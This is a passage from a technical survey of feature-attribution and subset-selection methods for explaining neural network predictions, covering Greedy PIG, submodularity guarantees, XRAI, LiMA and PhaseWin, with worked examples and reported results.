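- For any $\varepsilon > 0$, an algorithm with $O(\log n)$ rounds finds a subset worth at least $1/3 - \varepsilon$ of the best one, with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows. (The notation means that the number of rounds grows no faster than a constant times $\log n$.)
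- No algorithm with $\log n / (12 \log\log n)$ rounds can guarantee even a share of $1/\log n$, except with a probability of order $1/n$ or less.
- More generally, for any $r \le \log n$, no algorithm with $r$ rounds can guarantee a share of $n^{-1/(2r+2)}\,(r+3)\log^2 n$, with the same exception.

Their algorithm keeps a pool of candidates and evaluates random subsets of it in each round. If a typical random subset adds a lot of value, the algorithm selects the best one it has drawn. Otherwise it discards every candidate that adds little value, on average, to a random subset. Ene and Nguyễn (2018), in *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time*, raised the guaranteed share from about 1/3 to $1 - 1/e - \varepsilon$, with $O(\ln n / \varepsilon^2)$ rounds. So when $k$ is large, an algorithm can almost match the greedy guarantee in far fewer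 rounds.

The lower bounds from Balkanski and Singer, which Axiotis and colleagues cite in support of working in rounds, offer little direct support for doing so with photographs. For 150,528 colour values, $\log n / (12 \log\log n)$ is about 0.4, less than one round, so the second result excludes nothing at this size. With $r = 1$ and natural logarithms, the third result excludes only shares above 29 times the best value, which are impossible anyway. It starts to exclude possible shares only when $n$ reaches hundreds of trillions.

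The lower bounds also apply only to algorithms that use nothing but values of $G$. Ranking features by Shapley values estimated from random subsets is a one-round algorithm of this kind. IG with mask scaling isn't, because it uses gradients computed at partly faded inputs. A more practical reason to select features in rounds is that copies of one strong feature can fill the top of IG's ranking, as in the earlier example.

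### The algorithm

Greedy PIG replaces the marginal gains in the greedy algorithm with IG scores. The user chooses $z$, the number of features to add per round:

1. Start with $S$ empty.
2. Hold the mask entries of the features in $S$ at 1, raise all the others together from 0 to 1, and integrate the gradient along the way.
3. Add the $z$ unselected features with the highest scores to $S$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $S$ has $k$ features.

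With $\mathbf{1}_S$ for the mask that has a 1 for each feature in $S$ and 0 elsewhere, the score of an unselected feature $i$ is

$$a_i(S) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial s_i}\bigl(\mathbf{1}_S + t\,\mathbf{1}_{N \setminus S}\bigr)\,dt.$$

The first round is ordinary IG. In later rounds, the path starts from an image that already contains the selected parts of the photograph, so a feature scores well only if it adds something to them at some point along the path.

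For their image experiments, Axiotis and colleagues ran Greedy PIG for 100 rounds with 20 gradients each, a total of 2,000, which is the same number they used for IG. The plain greedy algorithm would need over two billion runs of the network to pick 15,000 colour values one at a time. Greedy PIG is therefore practical, although its rounds have to run one after another.

If 100 rounds rank all 150,528 colour values in equal batches, each round adds about 1,505 values. The scores within a batch all come from the same integral, so they do not account for features in that batch that duplicate each other. With two copies of a strong feature and $z = 2$, both copies are selected in the first round, as with IG. A small $z$ avoids this but takes more rounds.

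Axiotis and colleagues also describe Sequential Gradient, a version that needs less computation because it calculates one gradient per round instead of an integral. The result can depend on where along the path it takes that gradient. For $s_1 s_2 + 0.3 s_3$, the gradient is $(s_2, s_1, 0.3)$. At the start of the first path, this is (0, 0, 0.3), so the method picks feature 3 first, the same poor choice the plain greedy algorithm makes. Halfway along, it is (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), which favours features 1 and 2.

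### A case where the integral helps

Greedy PIG with $z = 1$ and $k = 2$ solves this example. The table shows the scores in each round, with the tie in the first round going to feature 1:

| Round | Already selected | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | feature 1 | – | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |

In the second round $s_1$ stays at 1, so the slope with respect to $s_2$ is 1 throughout instead of averaging 1/2. Greedy PIG selects {1, 2}, which is worth 1, whereas the plain greedy algorithm ended at 0.3. Because IG raises all features together, it credits features 1 and 2 for their joint value even though neither has any value alone.

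Selecting in rounds makes no difference here, because features 1 and 2 already have the two highest scores in the first round. It matters when features are redundant. In the earlier example with two copies of a strong feature, the second copy's score falls from 0.45 to 0 once the first is selected, so the method selects the weak feature next.

### Cases where it does worse than plain greedy

Every path in Greedy PIG ends at the full input, so a feature can earn credit for a combination that is too large for the chosen $k$. Consider

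$$g(s) = s_1 s_2 s_3 + 0.3\,s_4 + 0.2\,s_5$$

with $k = 2$. The first three features score 1/3 each in the first round, just ahead of feature 4 at 0.3. After the method selects feature 1, features 2 and 3 score 1/2 each, so it selects one of them. The resulting pair is worth 0, because the product needs all three features. The plain greedy algorithm selects features 4 and 5, which are worth 0.5 and are the best pair.

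Greedy PIG can also fall below 63% of the best value on functions that are monotone and submodular, such as the earlier example with ten copies of the strong feature. IG ranks the weak feature first there, so with $k = 1$ Greedy PIG reaches only 11% of the best value, while the plain greedy algorithm selects a copy and achieves the best value. Adding more copies and making the weak feature even weaker would make Greedy PIG's share arbitrarily small. With $k = 2$, Greedy PIG recovers because it selects a copy in the second round.

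So the 1978 theorem does not apply to Greedy PIG, even when the set function meets its conditions. The theorem requires each pick to have the highest marginal gain, and a feature's IG score can differ greatly from its marginal gain.

### Scores that no longer add up

Axiotis and colleagues give each feature the score it has when the method selects it. These scores do not satisfy completeness. For $g = s_1 s_2$ with one feature selected per round, the first feature gets 1/2 and the second gets 1, for a total of 1.5, although the output rises only from 0 to 1.

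Completeness does hold within each round, where the scores of all the unselected features add up to

$$\sum_{i \notin S} a_i(S) = g(\mathbf{1}) - g(\mathbf{1}_S).$$

In the first round this is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. Feature 1 alone is worth 0, so the second round still has a total of 1 to distribute, and all of it goes to feature 2. The final list takes one score from each round, so its scores come from two different totals.

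With redundant features, the total is too low. For $s_1 + s_2 - s_1 s_2$, where either feature is enough, the first feature gets 1/2 and the second gets 0, for a total of 1/2.

The scores are thus suitable for ranking features, but not for statements such as "this pixel accounts for 10% of the probability". A user who wants numbers that add up could calculate each feature's marginal gain in the order of selection. These gains always add up to the total change because they come from a path along the edges of the mask cube. For $s_1 s_2$, the gains are 0 and 1.

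### Conditions weaker than submodularity

Since few models are likely to be submodular, researchers have looked for weaker conditions under which greedy selection still works. Elenberg and colleagues use the submodularity ratio $\gamma$, which compares the gains of new elements one by one with their gain as a group:

$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,S} \frac{\sum_{j \in S}\bigl[G(L \cup \{j\}) - G(L)\bigr]}{G(L \cup S) - G(L)}.$$

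Here $L$ is the set of elements already present, and $S$ is a separate set of at most $k$ elements to add. If coffee alone is worth 5, milk alone is worth 1, and both together are worth 8, the ratio for adding both to the empty set is $6/8 = 0.75$. For submodular functions, $\gamma$ is at least 1.

The theorems deal with feature selection for statistical models such as linear and logistic regression, where $G(S)$ measures how well a model fits after training on only the columns in $S$. The guarantees also use $m$ and $M$, the smallest and largest curvature of the fit as a function of a few coefficients:

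| Method | How it selects $k$ columns | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot selection | Tests each column alone and keeps the best $k$ | $\gamma / k$ |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | Adds the column with the largest gradient, refits, and repeats | $1 - e^{-m/M}$ |
| Greedy selection | Adds the column with the highest gain after refitting, and repeats | $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ |

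With $\gamma = 1$ and $k = 30$, the guarantee is about 3% for one-shot selection and 63% for greedy selection. Orthogonal matching pursuit resembles Sequential Gradient because both use one gradient per round. This is probably the best theoretical argument for Greedy PIG's general approach.

The argument has two gaps when the model is a trained network and the features are pixels. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits the coefficients after every pick, while Greedy PIG leaves the network unchanged and only changes the mask. The curvature condition also requires the fit to be concave in the coefficients, but a network's output need not be concave in the mask. Even $s_1 s_2$ violates the condition, because it curves upwards when both entries increase together. Adding either feature alone gains 0 and adding both gains 1, so $\gamma$ is 0 and the guarantee of $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ is also 0.

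*Streaming Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues, 2017) had already used a greedy method to explain predictions about images. Its algorithm goes through the regions of an image in random order and keeps a region if its marginal gain exceeds a threshold. It selected 5 of 30 regions to explain predictions by the Inception V3 network. The explanations were about as good as those from LIME and took a tenth of the time. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image.

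Their algorithm has a guarantee in terms of $\gamma$, but even at $\gamma = 1$, the guaranteed value is less than 2% of the best value. They also point out that $\gamma$ is hard to compute and that adding a single element can change it drastically, so a user can't readily check whether a given photograph and network meet the condition.

Axiotis and colleagues do not prove that real networks satisfy any condition of this kind, so the evidence for using Greedy PIG on networks is experimental. Some later work no longer assumes such a condition. For example, *Less is More* (2025) selects image regions by marginal gain and states that its objective need not be submodular or monotone.

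### Results on photographs

Axiotis and colleagues compared five methods on 1,466 random ImageNet photographs with MobileNetV2. For each method they kept only the highest-ranked colour values, set the others to zero, and ran the network. They plotted the probability of the predicted class against the number of values kept, taking the median over all photographs. They also plotted the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities on the full photograph and those on the kept values. The table gives the areas under both curves:

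| Method | Class probability (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.264 | 2.081 |
| IG averaged over noisy copies | 0.443 | 1.137 |
| IG from a blurred to a sharp photograph | 0.190 | 2.081 |
| Guided IG | 0.262 | 2.064 |
| Greedy PIG | 0.849 | 0.666 |

The gap is very large. An area of 0.849 means the median class probability is already high when only a small part of the photograph is present. The two divergences of 2.081 agree to the fourth decimal place, although the same methods differ clearly in the other column, so one may be a copying error.

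The comparison reflects the difference between searching for a subset and dividing credit among pixels more than the merits of Greedy PIG's particular search. All four rivals divide credit, while the test scores nested subsets, which Greedy PIG also optimises. The table omits I-GOS, which searches for a mask and would have been a more demanding rival.

The second experiment depends less on the objective because it removes nothing from the image. Axiotis and colleagues arranged the most confidently classified photographs from 1,500 random ImageNet examples in 25 two-by-two grids. For each class in a grid, they checked whether most of the 15,000 highest-scoring values lay in that class's quadrant. Greedy PIG succeeded in 83% of cases and IG in 66%.

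If each grid contributes four cases, this is 83 successes out of 100, compared with 66. The difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but the sample is small and consists of easy photographs. The test is also coarse, since a method could place its scores on the wrong part of the snake and still find the right quadrant.

### Results on advertising data

The third experiment used Greedy PIG to choose columns for a whole dataset. The data come from the advertising company Criteo and have 39 columns for predicting whether a person will click on an ad. Axiotis and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on all the columns, ranked the columns with each method by combining scores over many examples, and then trained new networks on only the top $k$. The table shows the lowest validation loss, where smaller is better:

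| Method | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ | $k=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, 39 gradients | 0.4827 | 0.4641 | 0.4605 | 0.4533 |
| Sequential Gradient, 1 gradient per round | 0.4728 | 0.4629 | 0.4551 | 0.4508 |
| Greedy PIG, 5 gradients per round | 0.4723 | 0.4627 | 0.4531 | 0.4509 |

This test is fairer than the one on photographs because training new networks avoids unfamiliar inputs. Greedy PIG did better than IG at every size, and its 20 columns gave about the same loss as IG's 30. But the advantage shrank to 0.0014 at $k = 10$, and the paper gives no margins of error.

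Sequential Gradient, which computes one gradient per round, did almost as well as the version that computes five. All methods processed the same total amount of data, so each Sequential Gradient step used five times as many examples. On this dataset, at least, a finer integral helped only slightly more than a less noisy gradient.

The network design follows *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (Yasuda, Bateni and colleagues, 2022), which shares some authors with Greedy PIG. The method selects columns during training. It multiplies each unselected column by a trainable weight, and the weights always add up to 1, so the columns compete. It then keeps the column with the largest weight and repeats the process with the rest. To select $k$ of $n$ columns, it splits one training run into $k$ parts, whereas greedy selection would need roughly $kn$ training runs.

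Yasuda and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their method, Sequential Attention, is equivalent to orthogonal matching pursuit for linear regression, but they have no such proof for neural networks. On the Criteo data, Sequential Attention beat the alternatives they tested when selecting at least 15 columns, which fits the idea that rounds matter most when the model already has some of the information. Greedy PIG can be applied to a model that somebody else has already trained, but the published table has no row for Sequential Attention, so it does not show how much accuracy Greedy PIG loses in exchange for that convenience.

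### When users want equal credit

Axiotis and colleagues acknowledge that Greedy PIG is not meant for users who want redundant features to get equal scores. Suppose a lender's model receives both monthly and annual income, and either column is enough for the prediction. Selecting only one is right for building a smaller model, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know every column that can influence a decision. The second column would score 0 even though the model uses it whenever the first is missing. The choice between exact copies is also arbitrary, so a different tie-breaking rule would reverse the two scores.

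*MinShap* (2026) explicitly distinguishes attribution, which measures how much a feature contributes, from selection, which determines whether the feature is redundant once all the other information is available. The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal gains over many contexts, whereas MinShap takes their minimum. By that rule, two exact copies of a feature would both count as redundant, because each adds nothing when the other is present. Removing both would lose the information, so this test cannot replace a search that adds or removes features one at a time.

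### Later adaptive methods

Several later methods also adapt their calculations step by step. *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) builds the integration path iteratively, using gradients from both the input and a contrasting example, and constructs a new baseline in the process. As a path method, it keeps completeness, which Greedy PIG gives up. But because it adapts the path rather than a set of selected features, nothing in its design prevents redundant features from sharing credit.

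*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) applies a single correction after a one-shot ranking. It ranks units inside a language model, instead of input features, to choose which to keep. The units with the highest scores form a core. For each unit near the cut-off, the method samples eight core units, measures how much more the unit achieves together with each of them than the two achieve separately, and takes the median. The unit's score rises if the median is positive and stays the same if it is negative.

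This can move a unit up the ranking when it is weak alone but valuable in combination, such as feature 2 in $s_1 s_2$ when feature 1 is already in the core. The method ignores negative results, so it doesn't move duplicates down. It therefore corrects for missed combinations, whereas Greedy PIG's rounds mainly correct for redundancy.

Other researchers have gone back to measuring actual marginal gains, which is feasible when the elements are a few dozen image regions instead of 150,528 colour values. *PhaseWin* (2026) found that plain greedy search over regions gave the best insertion and deletion results overall in its ImageNet tests. Its faster search ran the network about 52% as many times and kept about 95% of the area under the greedy insertion curve.

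## Ordering image regions by subset search

Dividing a photograph into 50 regions makes greedy search practical. The search tests 50 candidates for first place, 49 for second and so on, for a total of 1,275 subsets. The ordering is less detailed, however, because all the pixels in a region are added or removed together.

### Why regions have steadier scores

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to prefer regions. The paper simulates images of only two pixels, each with a value from 0 to 255. The model's output was 1 when both pixels were 127 and a random number between 0 and 0.5 at the other points of a 20 by 20 grid, with smooth interpolation between points. At the peak, a modest change in either pixel flips the prediction, so both pixels ought to get credit. But for some of the random models, IG gave one pixel a score of 0, because the path from the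 baseline crosses areas far from the peak, where the random values affect how the credit is split. The sum of the two scores was still reliable, since completeness fixes it.

The two pixels in this example are the whole image, but completeness doesn't fix the total for a region that covers only part of an image. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe a picture of a cat and a dog in which adding the cat raises the probability of "cat" from about 0 to 1.0, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6. They infer that the dog's pixels add up to −0.4. That holds on a path that adds the cat and then the dog, but IG fades in both animals together, so the dog's total can differ. Adding up pixel scores cancels some noise, but a region's total still need not equal its marginal gain.

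### XRAI

XRAI ranks regions by their IG scores in four steps:

1. Divide the photograph into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, six times, at settings from fine to coarse. Drop segments smaller than 20 pixels and widen the rest by 5 pixels so that they include the edges of objects.
2. Compute IG with a black and a white baseline and combine the scores.
3. Start with an empty mask. For each remaining segment, add up the scores of the pixels that the mask does not yet cover, and divide by the number of those pixels.
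4. Add the segment with the highest result to the mask, and repeat step 3 until the mask covers the photograph or no segments remain.

Most pixels belong to about six segments, so the result depends less on any one way of dividing the image. Suppose a segment of 100 pixels has a total score of 0.30, and a larger segment of 400 pixels contains it and has a total of 0.60. The scores per pixel are 0.003 and 0.0015, so XRAI adds the small segment first. The large one then counts only for its other 300 pixels, which have a total of 0.30, or 0.001 per pixel. (The published results use a variant that scores the union of the segment and the mask. Kapishnikov and colleagues say that the version described here can do better.)

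On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, XRAI scored 0.836 for separating object from background, compared with 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for IG with the same two baselines. Part of this gain probably comes from the segments, which tend to follow the edges of objects whatever the network does. XRAI and Grad-CAM scored nearly the same on the paper's own information curves, which measure the network's response instead.

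XRAI computes the pixel scores once and never runs the network on the regions it has chosen, so it can't detect when a region has become redundant. If the two copies of the strong feature and the weak feature from the earlier example were regions of the same size, XRAI would pick both copies first, as IG does, whereas a search that measured marginal gains would pick the weak region second.

### LiMA

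Ruoyu Chen and colleagues presented a search of that kind in 2024, under the name submodular subset selection. It used an existing heat map to form the regions. Its successor, LiMA, which *Less is More* describes, needs no heat map. LiMA divides an image into about 49 superpixels, which are clusters of similar neighbouring pixels, or uses the outlines that a network called Segment Anything draws around objects. It then runs the classifier on candidate subsets and scores each subset $S$ with a weighted sum of four terms:

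- consistency (weight 20), which measures how well the classifier's internal features match the target class when only $S$ is visible;
- collaboration (weight 5), which measures how badly they match it when everything except $S$ is visible;
- confidence (weight 0.05), which is high when the classifier strongly favours some class;
- effectiveness (weight 0.01), which is high when the regions in $S$ differ from one another.

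The choice of regions affects the results. With CLIP, a network that matches images with text, superpixels gave a deletion score of 0.093 and an insertion score of 0.744, while the outlines from Segment Anything gave 0.191 and 0.715. *Less is More* attributes the difference to outlines that are too large and mix helpful with harmful content.

To save time, LiMA fills the ranking from both ends. In each round, it puts the region with the highest gain at the front. It then considers the eight regions with the lowest gains and puts at the back the one that adds least to the regions already there. This takes 805 evaluations for 49 regions instead of 1,225. On ImageBind, a network for images, text and sound, the time per image fell from 32 to 20 seconds, but the insertion score also fell, from 0.810 to 0.746.

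LiMA also turns the ranking into scores for a heat map. The first region gets a fixed score, and each later region gets its predecessor's score minus the size of the change it causes in the sum of consistency and collaboration. These scores can mislead and are less informative than the ranking. If the classifier depends on only one region, every other region causes a change of 0 and gets the same score as the one that matters.

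### The two-sided objective

With equal weights, LiMA's first two terms amount to the objective that *PhaseWin* analyses. Write $U$ for the ground set of regions and $G(X)$ for the output when only the regions in $X$ are visible. The two-sided objective is

$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X).$$

The first term is high if the regions in $X$ suffice on their own. The difference $G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$ is high if removing these regions from the full image lowers the output.

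The second part can help greedy search find a better subset. In the earlier example $s_1 s_2 + 0.3\,s_3$, greedy search on $G$ starts with region 3 and misses the best pair. Removing region 1 from the full image lowers the output by 1, so adding region 1 first increases $F$ by $0 + 1 = 1$, compared with $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$ for region 3. Greedy search on $F$ therefore takes regions 1 and 2 first.

This may be why the objective also helps with insertion scores, which measure only sufficiency. On images that ImageBind misclassified, LiMA's insertion score for the correct class was 0.468. It fell to 0.295 without the collaboration term and to 0.269 without the consistency term.

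However, $F$ can also favour duplicates. In the example with two copies of a strong region, once the search has taken one copy, adding the second leaves $G(X)$ unchanged but removes the last copy from the complement. This raises $F$ by 0.9, while adding the weak region raises it by only 0.2. The search therefore takes both copies first, as IG and XRAI do. With three or more copies, this problem does not occur at the second pick, because another copy remains in the complement.

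Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. The smallest sufficient subset should leave out the second copy, but someone looking for the regions whose removal would destroy the prediction needs both.

### Why the objective is not submodular

Chen and colleagues justified greedy search with the 63% guarantee for monotone submodular functions. *PhaseWin* proves that this guarantee can't apply to the two-sided objective except in a trivial case. Adding the values of $F$ for a subset and its complement gives

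$$F(X) + F(U \setminus X) = 2\,G(U),$$

because the other terms cancel. The sum is the same for every $X$. It follows that adding region $i$ to $X$ brings the same gain as adding it to the regions outside $X$ and $i$:

$$F(X \cup \{i\}) - F(X) = F(U \setminus X) - F\bigl(U \setminus (X \cup \{i\})\bigr).$$

In particular, a region's gain is the same whether it joins first or last. If $F$ is submodular, the gain can never grow as other regions join, so it must stay constant. $F$ is then also supermodular, and each region adds a fixed amount. One could then sort the regions once instead of searching.

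Suppose the network needs all three regions of an image, so that $G$ is 1 for the full set and 0 for every other subset. The gains of region 1 are as follows:

| Regions already selected | $F$ before adding region 1 | $F$ after adding region 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The gain falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back to 1, so $F$ is neither submodular nor supermodular. $F$ has the same values if any one of the three regions is sufficient, so a user can't tell from these values alone whether the network needs all the regions or just one.

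The proof relies on equal weights for the two sides. With LiMA's weights of 20 and 5, the values for a subset and its complement no longer add up to a constant. If we ignore the two small terms, the weighted objective can be submodular without being additive, but only if $G$ is submodular.

That seems unlikely for real networks. In a greedy search on a monotone submodular function, no gain is larger than the one before, so a single increase in the gains rules out submodularity. *PhaseWin* plots the curves for one image and two object detectors. For Grounding DINO, the gains mostly shrink but sometimes grow. For Florence-2, they tend to grow, which suggests that the regions affect its output mainly in combination.

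### What other papers claim

Two lemmas in an early version of *Less is More* state that its objective is submodular and monotone if every added region contributes to the explanation. This can fail for the effectiveness term alone, which sums each region's distance to its nearest neighbour in $S$. Two regions at distance 1 have a total of 2, but adding an exact copy of one lowers the total to 1. The current version assumes neither property.

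Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, still call their objectives submodular, although they adopt three of LiMA's four terms. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, more cautiously call their search "submodular-optimization-inspired" and do not rely on a guarantee, because the score comes from a nonlinear network.

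*PhaseWin* replaces submodularity with an assumption about blocks of regions, such as all the patches that show the snake's head. It assumes that

$$F(X) = \Phi(B(X)) + R(X),$$

where $B(X)$ is the set of blocks with at least one region in $X$, $\Phi$ is a monotone submodular function of those blocks, and $R$ grows only slightly with each region. The first patch of the head brings most of the head's value, and later patches add little. Given this and some conditions on the accuracy of its shortcuts, *PhaseWin* proves that its search can come close to the greedy guarantee for $F$, apart from a correction for $R$. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of regions times the number of blocks.

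A high $F$ doesn't ensure a high $G$. In an example from the paper, the regions form a row, and $G$ counts the neighbouring pairs in which exactly one region is selected. Every subset has the same count as its complement, and the full set has a count of 0, so $F$ is 0 everywhere and can't guide the search. Selecting the regions from left to right never raises $G$ above 1, while selecting every other region maximises $G$ because it splits every pair. *PhaseWin* therefore also assumes that $F$ stays between two linear functions of $G$.

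The block assumption has a more serious problem. Suppose two patches of the head form a block. If one of them joins first, it activates the block and brings a large gain. If it joins last, the other patch has already activated the block, so the gain is only a small change in $R$. But the two gains must be equal, by the same identity that rules out submodularity. The assumptions can therefore hold only if every block is a single region. There are then as many blocks as regions, and the bound on model runs is quadratic, as for greedy search. So the theorem does not explain why PhaseWin is fast, and the case for PhaseWin rests on experiments.

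### How PhaseWin searches

PhaseWin measures the gains of all remaining regions only at the start of a phase, not before every pick:

1. Measure the gains of all remaining regions and select the best one. Its gain becomes the reference for the phase.
2. Put regions with nearly as high a gain into a pool, postpone those with a lower gain to the next phase, and discard those with almost none.
3. Take the most promising regions in the pool, usually up to 16 at a time, and measure some of their gains again. Select a region or postpone it according to the new gain.
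4. End the phase when a new gain falls too far below the reference.

This works well when one selection doesn't greatly change the value of the others, because the gains from step 1 then remain a good guide for several picks.

### Results on ImageNet

*PhaseWin* compares the methods on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP and up to 50 regions per photograph. Two of the competing methods, RISE and HSIC, hide random parts of the image. RISE averages the masks, weighted by the network's output, and HSIC measures how strongly the output depends on each part.

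| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.421 | 0.501 | not reported |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.262 | 1,536 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |

Each value of $F$ needs two runs, one for the subset and one for its complement, so a full greedy ranking of 50 regions would take about 2,550 runs. The average was lower, probably because the segmentation program often produced fewer regions than requested.

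PhaseWin scored 0.025 lower on insertion but needed half as many runs, which seems a good trade-off. The large lead over the other methods is weaker evidence, because the search optimises nearly the same quantities that the test measures, and IG does slightly better on a correlation-based measure in the same table. The comparison also leaves out XRAI, a natural rival.

The result for IG looks odd. A random order would average about the same score for insertion and deletion, so IG did worse than chance here. In *Less is More*, IG scored 0.356 for insertion and 0.160 for deletion with the same type of network. Converting pixel scores into region scores may have hurt IG in the PhaseWin experiment.

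PhaseWin trails greedy search by much more on some images than on others. Across 27,000 comparisons with three networks, including misclassified photographs, greedy search led by 0.041 on average. It led by more than 0.10 in 13.1% of cases, which accounted for over half of its total advantage. *PhaseWin* attributes the large gaps to regions that are too small for the network's evidence, and shows three of the worst cases in which larger regions closed most of the gap. It also reports that the average gap falls below 0.02 without the difficult cases, but removing a method's worst results always improves its average. A user with a single photograph to explain can't tell in advance whether it is a difficult case.

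PhaseWin also fell further behind greedy search when the target was a class the network had failed to predict. On misclassified photographs, it reached 93% of the greedy insertion score for the wrong class the network predicted, but only 87% for the correct class.

### Object detection

A detector outputs what an object is and where it is, so $G$ has to reflect both. Gupta and colleagues build on the scores used in Visual Precision Search, a greedy method. These scores reward regions that help the detector locate the target object and regions whose removal harms the detection.

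*PhaseWin* tests its search on Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a text description. On correctly detected objects in MS COCO photographs divided into 50 regions, PhaseWin had an insertion score of 0.479 and needed 537 runs, while greedy search scored 0.520 and needed 2,549. With the same settings, PhaseWin needed 707 runs for 64 regions and 1,193 for 100, compared with 4,133 and 10,100 for greedy search. PhaseWin's runs grew close to linearly with the number of regions, although this is based on only three sizes.

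On Florence-2, PhaseWin needed 2,184 runs on the same kind of task, only 14% fewer than greedy search. This is consistent with the earlier curves, because a region whose value depends on other regions may look unimportant at the start of a phase.

Search can also help with detection errors. When Grounding DINO missed an object, PhaseWin searched 100 regions of the photograph for those that would make the detector find it. PhaseWin's insertion score was 0.216, compared with 0.210 for greedy search and 0.154 for RISE. A faster search like PhaseWin can beat greedy search because greedy search isn't always optimal.

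A subset that restores the right answer does not prove that the hidden regions caused the error, because a search through hundreds of subsets may find one that triggers the right class for odd reasons, like the adversarial masks in I-GOS. *Less is More* therefore describes such regions as counterfactual evidence rather than formally identified causes.

### Captions

For image captions, *PhaseWin* defines $G$ as the average probability of chosen words or pieces of words in the caption, given the words before them. It tests two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that writes text about images, on 275 photographs. On the larger model, greedy search had an insertion score of 0.628, compared with 0.616 for PhaseWin and 0.554 for RISE. PhaseWin used 1,402 runs, about half as many as greedy search.

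The methods' scores are closer here than on ImageNet, probably because the model can predict many words from the earlier part of the sentence. On words that depend more on the image, greedy search scored 0.572, PhaseWin 0.554 and RISE 0.461.

### Unfamiliar photographs

Gupta and colleagues found that subset searches did worse on photographs that differ from the training data, such as birds from another dataset. Insertion and deletion scores worsened by up to 40%, and the selected regions often included background. But the network may rely on the background in such photographs or be less sure of its prediction, so a worse score does not show that the search failed.

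To fix this, Gupta and colleagues replace LiMA's confidence term. They add random noise to the network's weights several times and measure how strongly the output responds to changes in each layer. If the responses are far from those on the training data, the subset gets a low confidence score. They report better scores on familiar and unfamiliar photographs.

### Training

Jiao and colleagues use region search to change the network itself. If a network recognises a snake by its head, it should also rely on the head when the photograph is flipped. They run LiMA on the original photograph until the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. They keep only photographs that the network classifies correctly and confidently and whose selected area is small.

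Jiao and colleagues then train the network so that the search on the flipped photograph follows the same order. They can't train it directly on the greedy choices, because a choice jumps from one region to another instead of changing smoothly. They therefore use a loss based on the scores that determine the choices. At each step, the loss pushes the flipped version of the correct region to score higher than the other candidates. At the last step, it also pushes the score of the selected regions to reach the stopping threshold.

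With the ViT-B/16 network on 100 ImageNet classes, agreement between explanations of original and transformed photographs rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The insertion score improved by 52.1% and the deletion score by 62.2%, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. Some of this improvement follows directly from the loss, which rewards high scores on partly hidden photographs. Training with this loss also makes such photographs more typical of the network's training data.

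Accuracy on transformed photographs is a more independent test. On the full ImageNet dataset, this accuracy rose by 0.55 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, while accuracy on the original photographs fell by at most 0.30. These gains are small compared with the change in the explanations, so making the region rankings more consistent improved recognition only slightly.

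## Assigning a score to a group of features

XRAI scores an image region by adding up its pixels' IG scores, whereas greedy search uses the region's marginal gain. There are other ways to score a group, and they can disagree even on a very small set function. Let $G$ be 1 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise. The group {1, 2} then has at least five defensible scores:

| Score of {1, 2} | Calculation | Result |
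|---|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | $1/3 + 1/3$ | 2/3 |
| Shapley value as one merged player | Average of $G(\{1,2\}) - G(\varnothing)$ and $G(\{1,2,3\}) - G(\{3\})$ | 1/2 |
| Cost of removal | $G(\{1,2,3\}) - G(\{3\})$ | 1 |
| Value alone | $G(\{1,2\}) - G(\varnothing)$ | 0 |
| Dividend | $G(\{1,2\}) - G(\{1\}) - G(\{2\}) + G(\varnothing)$ | 0 |

The 2/3 is what features 1 and 2 receive together when the three features share the total as individuals. The 1/2 is the group's share when it counts as a single participant alongside feature 3. Someone who wants to know how much the output would fall without the group needs the drop from removing it, which is 1. The group's value alone, which is 0, shows whether the group is enough by itself. The dividend measures only what the pair adds beyond its members' separate contributions when every other feature is absent.

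### Dividends

The dividend of a subset $T$ is the part of $G(T)$ that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call it the Möbius transform and give the formula

$$d(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, G(S).$$

Among the breakfast drinks, the dividend is $7 - 5 - 4 = -2$ for coffee and tea, and $8 - 5 - 1 = +2$ for coffee and milk.

Adding the dividends of all the subsets inside $S$, including the empty set, gives back its value:

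$$G(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} d(T).$$

In the three-feature game, the only nonzero dividend is $d(\{1,2,3\}) = 1$. If instead any two of the three features are enough for an output of 1, each pair has a dividend of 1. The triple has a dividend of $-2$, because the pairs' dividends add up to 3 while the output for the full set is 1.

Each score in the first table is a weighted sum of dividends. For a group $A$, the weights on a nonempty subset $T$ are as follows:

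| Score of group $A$ | Weight on $d(T)$ |
|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | $\lvert T \cap A\rvert / \lvert T\rvert$ |
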